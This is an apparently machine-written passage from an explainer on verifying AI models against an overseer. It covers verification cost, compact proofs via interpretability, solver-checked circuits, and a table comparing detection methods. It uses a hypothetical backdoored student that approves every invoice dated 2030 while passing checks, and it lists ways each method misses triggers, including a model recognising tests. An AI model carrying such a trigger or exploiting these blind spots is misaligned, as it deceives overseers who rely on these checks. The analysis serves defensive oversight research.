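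Shah objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer takes a lot of resources. Verification would also have to generalise from a limited number of the overseer's answers to all possible inputs. He thought passing guarantees from one model to the next might be possible in theory but very resource-intensive in practice.

Christiano replied that a specification faster than the student wouldn't help much, and that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the student, verification should also take somewhat more. Shah then suggested that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio would worsen in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this holds in general, since verification might add little to the compute needed for training if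 the property is easy to satisfy and the student's task is hard to learn. Shah agreed that his point was not always true and so not a clear obstruction.

Christiano's reply seems right about the computation needed for each run, but the experiments suggest that the total time can grow much faster than the size of the network. ReluDiff took 78 seconds to complete all 100 whole-image proofs on the digit network with two layers of 512 neurons. On the network with four layers of 1,024, which has about six times as many weights, it took about 1,800 times as long and completed only 22 of the 100 proofs. A slow, careful model of the overseer would be larger than either network.

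The number of queries depends on the method. For one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff divided the inputs into about 66,000 regions, while a single-network verifier needed over 66 million. A person could not practically answer either number of queries. Bound propagation also needs limits that hold across a whole region, and a person judges single cases, so in practice the specification has to be a network or a program.

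### Using interpretability to shorten proofs

Bound propagation works through a network's arithmetic without using any knowledge of how the network reaches its answers. Researchers who have that knowledge may be able to write a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had a single layer, containing only attention, and its task was to read K numbers and output the largest.

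In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the proof is a program V(θ, E) that takes the model's weights θ and a researcher's explanation E, and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy over a distribution of inputs. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation will usually make it too low to be useful.

Suppose a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63. Without an explanation of how the model works, the program can find its exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and counting the correct answers. If researchers discover that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, the program can use far fewer checks. Roughly, it can compare the attention that each pair of numbers receives (4,096 pairs), check how strongly each number supports each possible answer (another 4,096), and assume the worst case for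 everything else.

The second proof is far shorter, but its allowance for everything else lowers the bound. Longer proofs can calculate more of the rest exactly. The experiments gave preliminary evidence that better understanding makes proofs more efficient, and that researchers can use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation is.

The main obstacle was that small errors with no visible structure added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can change the model's score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically add up to 0.1 or less. A proof has to allow for the case where all 100 have the same sign and add up to 1. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests replacing this worst case with a typical case, which would make the result a heuristic estimate instead of a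 proof.

The researchers also failed to shorten much of the proof for the circuit that turns the attended numbers into output scores. The bound concerns average accuracy, so it can't rule out failures on a rare group of inputs.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) aims for exact agreement on a finite set of inputs. The researchers extract a circuit from a transformer and write a short program that should behave the same way. They then use a logic solver to search for an input on which the two give different answers. The solver either returns one or proves that none exists. If the circuit is too complicated for the solver, the researchers build a simpler substitute, check it against the circuit on every input in the set, and verify the program against the substitute.

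This could give an overseer a short program to judge, which is easier to inspect than a table of weights. But the proof covers only the extracted circuit or its substitute, and it assumes exact arithmetic, while the real model rounds its numbers. Another part of the model may also be able to produce the same output. For example, a student's normal circuit for approving payments could pass the check while another part of the network approved every invoice dated 2030.

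### When each method finds nothing

Formal verification, like random tests and gradient searches, could miss the invoice student's two-condition trigger. A verifier might prove that the student matches a learned overseer on every invoice dated before 2030, but that proof would not help find the trigger. The table compares the three approaches.

| | White-box search and estimation | Behavioural red-teaming | Formal verification |
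|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The student's weights or activations, and a score, suspected feature or related model to guide the work | Access to the student's outputs, and an overseer to judge them | The weights of student and reference, an exact property and a stated set of inputs |
| What finding nothing means | A failed search is weak evidence; a low estimate is a best guess without a guarantee | After n clean random tests, the failure rate on similar inputs is probably below 3/n; a failed directed search gives no such limit | A completed proof rules out every departure in the set; "unknown" leaves the question open |
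| Scale reached | Audits of models with 70 billion parameters; estimates down to 10⁻⁹ for simple events on models of up to 2.6 billion | Any model or complete agent that testers can run | About 4 million weights, for small changes to one image |
| Main way it misleads | The score is flat near the trigger, or the estimate treats related activations as independent | The tests omit the trigger, or the student recognises them | The reference is wrong, or the set omits the trigger |
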